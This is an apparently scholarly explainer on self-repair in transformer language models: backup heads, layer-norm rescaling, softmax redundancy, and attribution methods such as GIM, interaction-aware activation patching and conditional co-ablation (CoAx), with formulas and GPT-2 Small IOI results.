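In self-repair, other parts of a model make up for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues found it in the backup name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies it by ablating whole layers, and uses a toy model to distinguish it from erasure. A component writes $x = u$, a later part adds $f$, and the output is $y = x + f$. If $f = -x$, the later part erases whatever the component writes, so the output is always 0. If $f$ is normally 0 but becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, the output is always $u$. Ablating the component leaves the output unchanged in both cases, although the component contributes nothing in the first and normally supplies the whole output in the second.

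Something like erasure also happens without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2.

To measure self-repair for single heads, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without going through later components. Self-repair is the difference between this effect and how far the logit falls after the replacement. If a head directly adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

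Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, and so did heads in other models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. A fixed correction factor therefore could not turn ablation results into accurate scores.

Some of this repair doesn't involve a backup head at all. Before computing the logits, the model applies layer normalisation, which divides the numbers at each position by a scale $S$ that reflects their overall size. Removing a head often makes the numbers smaller, so the division enlarges whatever is left. If the scale changes from $S$ to $S'$ and the replacement output has no direct effect of its own, the logit changes by

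$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{DE},$$

where DE is the direct effect of the removed head. Take an invented case with a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% rescaling hides more than half of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. It should matter less for logit differences, which tend to be smaller than logits. On GPT-2 Small's average IOI logit difference of 3.56, the same ratio would restore only 0.07.

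The replacement value matters here too. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with outputs from unrelated text, on 99% when they used an average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

### Self-repair inside one attention head

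Edin and colleagues identified another kind of self-repair, which comes from the softmax function that turns a head's raw attention scores into attention weights. Suppose the weights on three positions are [0.5, 0.5, 0] and the values the head reads there are [1, 1, 0], so its output is 1. Removing the first position's score moves all the attention to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output unchanged. Removing both moves the attention to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

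This is the OR function again, with positions instead of heads. For example, if a sentence mentions Mary twice before the model has to predict her name, a name mover could copy "Mary" from either place.

The gradient misses these positions as well. Write $z$ for the model's output and $g_k = \partial z/\partial s_k$ for its slope with respect to the weight on position $k$. Raising one score increases its own weight and takes attention away from every other position:

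$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1 - s_j), \qquad \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j} = -s_j s_k \quad (k \ne j).$$

The chain rule combines these effects:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big((1 - s_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k \ne j} s_k g_k\Big) = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

The last step holds because the other weights add up to $1 - s_j$. A term in the final sum is small if position $k$ gets little attention, or if attending there would help about as much as attending to position $j$. With weights of [0.49, 0.49, 0.02] and the same values as before, the slope for the first score is $0.49 \times (0.49 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 1)$, or about 0.01, while the slope for the first attention weight is 1. A method that works backwards through the score will therefore underrate every earlier component that helped set that score through the head's queries and keys.

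Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern among the most influential 1% of attention weights in several language models. They found it in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 times depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on how similar the slopes $g_k$ have to be. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, as expected from the OR example.

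### How GIM changes the backward pass

GIM, short for Gradient Interaction Modifications, is Edin and colleagues' attempt to correct for self-repair. It keeps the EAP formula and changes how the backward pass computes the slopes:

- **Softmax temperature.** GIM divides the attention scores by 2 before recomputing the softmax for the backward pass. This changes the weights in the last example to about [0.45, 0.45, 0.09]. The third position, which has a different value, now counts for more, so the slopes for the first two scores at least double.
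- **Layer normalisation.** GIM treats the scale as a constant, so rescaling can't hide a component's contribution.
- **Multiplication.** GIM uses the same halving rule as AttnLRP and RelP.

The forward pass stays the same, and GIM needs only one backward pass. These are the averages over the 11 combinations of task and model in *MIB*:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
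| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs in all 11 combinations, so it is better at finding connections that help the model. It had no clear advantage on CMD, which measures how closely the circuits match the model.

CMD is the more relevant of the two measures for judging faithfulness, because a circuit without GPT-2 Small's negative name movers performs better than the model it is supposed to explain. Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because it ignores the signs of the scores, so a method that correctly identifies a harmful connection adds it to the circuit and may score worse as a result. Their complaint is fair for small circuits.

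The softmax change, which corrects for attention self-repair, may also contribute the least. Edin and colleagues scored words with one change turned off at a time. Average comprehensiveness across five models and six datasets fell from 0.67 to 0.66 without the softmax change, to 0.55 without the constant scale, and to 0.36 without the halving. They didn't repeat this test on circuits, where the softmax change might matter more.

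Halving can also introduce errors, because it is meant for components that affect both of the quantities being multiplied. An S-inhibition head changes the name movers' queries without changing the keys at the two names. The ordinary gradient correctly counts that route once, so halving removes half of its contribution. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse for components that contribute more to one side of a multiplication than to the other.

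They also say that whether to estimate joint or single effects depends on the causal question. Their example, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would be fatal. Preventing only one soldier from firing would not save the prisoner, so testing the soldiers one at a time makes neither appear responsible. Finding out who was responsible requires considering what would happen if neither fired. But for predicting what happens if one rifle jams, the single effect of zero is the right answer. GIM assumes that a change always affects all the interacting attention scores together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive, and it may be false for some inputs.

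### Interaction effects in activation patching

When either of two heads is enough (OR), removing one has little effect, but restoring one recovers the behavior. When both are needed (AND), the reverse is true, so measuring both effects can distinguish a backup from a necessary partner. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 IOI prompts and contrasting prompts with three unrelated names. They measured how far the logit difference fell when they corrupted a head in the intact prompt, and how far it rose when they restored a head in the contrasting one.

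The effect of corrupting minus the effect of restoring is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. It is −1 for OR and +1 for AND. These are the average results for six heads, in logits:

| Head | Role | Restoring | Corrupting | Interaction | Average of the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 | 1.43 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 | 0.31 |
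| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.82 | 0.38 | −0.44 | 0.60 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 | 0.30 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | +1.24 | 0.60 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | +1.06 | 0.55 |

The last column is the Shapley value in a game with only two players, the head and everything else. The values could be different with all 144 heads as players. L10H0 and L8H6 both score 0.60, but L10H0 has more effect when the rest of the model lacks the right information, while L8H6 has an effect only when the rest of the model has it.

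Neither the effect of corrupting a head nor the effect of restoring it gives a good ranking on its own. Corrupting L9H6 raises the logit difference, so ranking by corruption puts this name mover 142nd out of 144 heads. Ranking by restoration leaves eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads out of the top 26. Those heads help to signal that a name has occurred twice, but the contrasting prompt contains no repeated name for the rest of the circuit to process. The restoring effect also varies widely across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than its average for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit.

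Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction depends on how far the two prompts differ and how curved the model's response is:

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_h^{\mathsf T}\,\bar H\,\delta_r.$$

Here $\delta_h$ is the change in the head's output between the prompts, and $\delta_r$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head. The matrix $\bar H$ contains the average curvature, which measures how quickly the slopes change. If the later layers only add up their inputs, the curvature is zero and corrupting and restoring give the same result.

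More similar prompts make the interaction smaller but can also hide part of the circuit. When the contrasting prompt only swaps the two names, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 in the ranking by corruption. Interactions are also rare in transformers compiled from short programs, which researchers use to check circuit searches against a known answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially none in 99 of 129 such programs. A search method could therefore do well on compiled models and still misrank the heads of GPT-2.

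A negative interaction suggests redundancy, but it doesn't show which head is the substitute. Of the eight backup name movers, four behave much like the main ones, and all four have negative interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three main name movers to see whether these four would then matter more, but three hardly changed. Another backup, L10H2, had a small interaction in the intact model, but the effect of corrupting it rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were ablated. One has to ablate heads in combination to find out which ones replace which.

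Interactions between heads also make it hard to interpret the damage from removing a whole circuit. Ablating the 26 published heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when it is missing. Comprehensiveness therefore depends on both what the removed heads contributed and how the remaining heads behave without them. A set of heads could score too high if the remaining heads push towards the wrong answer after its removal, just as compensation may have lowered the 22% for Mahale's six heads.

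### Conditional co-ablation

If backups become important only when the main heads are missing, the obvious way to find them is to remove the main heads and test the others again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a method called CoAx:

1. Set each candidate head's output to zero in the intact model and record how the logits change.
2. Set the outputs of the known main heads to zero, all together.
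3. With those heads still missing, set each candidate's output to zero again and record the further change.
4. Rank the candidates by how much the size of their effect has grown.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability $p_i$ in the intact model:

$$E(\delta) = \sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i.$$

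CoAx averages this over prompts. It doesn't require the right answer, but someone has to specify the main heads. With the three name movers as the main heads, computing it for the other 141 heads of GPT-2 Small takes 283 forward passes per prompt, not counting the ordinary run.

Gong and colleagues tested whether methods could pick out the eight published backups from the 141 candidates. These are the AUROC scores (0.5 is chance):

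| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ablating one head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| EAP-IG in the intact model | 0.581 |
| Gradient × activation in the intact model | 0.650 |
| Gradient × activation with the name movers removed | 0.767 |
| Growth in gradient × activation after the removal | 0.911 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after the removal, since even a simple gradient does well when used this way. Removing the right heads is essential. When Gong and colleagues instead removed 16 wrong sets of three heads, chosen because removing them disturbed the model about as much, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. Layer normalisation doesn't explain the result, because holding its scale fixed raised the AUROC to 0.983.

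The poor result for EAP-IG is compatible with the OR example. Integrated gradients give a backup half the credit there only because the path turns down the main component along with the backup. Gong and colleagues moved the outputs of one attention layer at a time. When they scored the two backups in layer 11, the name movers in layers 9 and 10 stayed fully on, so the path never reached the states in which those backups matter. The four backups in layer 10 shared their path with only one of the three name movers. EAP-IG-inputs, which changes all the heads together, might work better, but Gong and colleagues didn't test it.

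The test also favours CoAx, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their effects after removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five backups without removing any heads. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list and single ablation scored 0.444. Single ablation was almost certain to miss heads chosen for contributing little, so CoAx's score is more informative.

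The published backups behave somewhat like an OR. Removing the three name movers lowered the average logit difference, originally 2.57, by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all 11 lowered it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the two separate effects.

But the backups explain only part of the repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11 logits, and that of the other 133 heads by 1.17. Those 133 include the negative name movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of these, L10H7, starts to help once the name movers are gone. A good part of the repair may therefore come from heads that stop suppressing "Mary" rather than heads that take over the copying.

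CoAx's advantage is less clear outside the IOI task. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by each method, and measured how much worse the models became at continuing repeated sequences. Removing the heads chosen by CoAx hurt performance more than removing random heads in every model, 6.7 times as much on average. For heads chosen by two gradient scores computed only in the intact model, the averages were 6.6 and 6.9 times.
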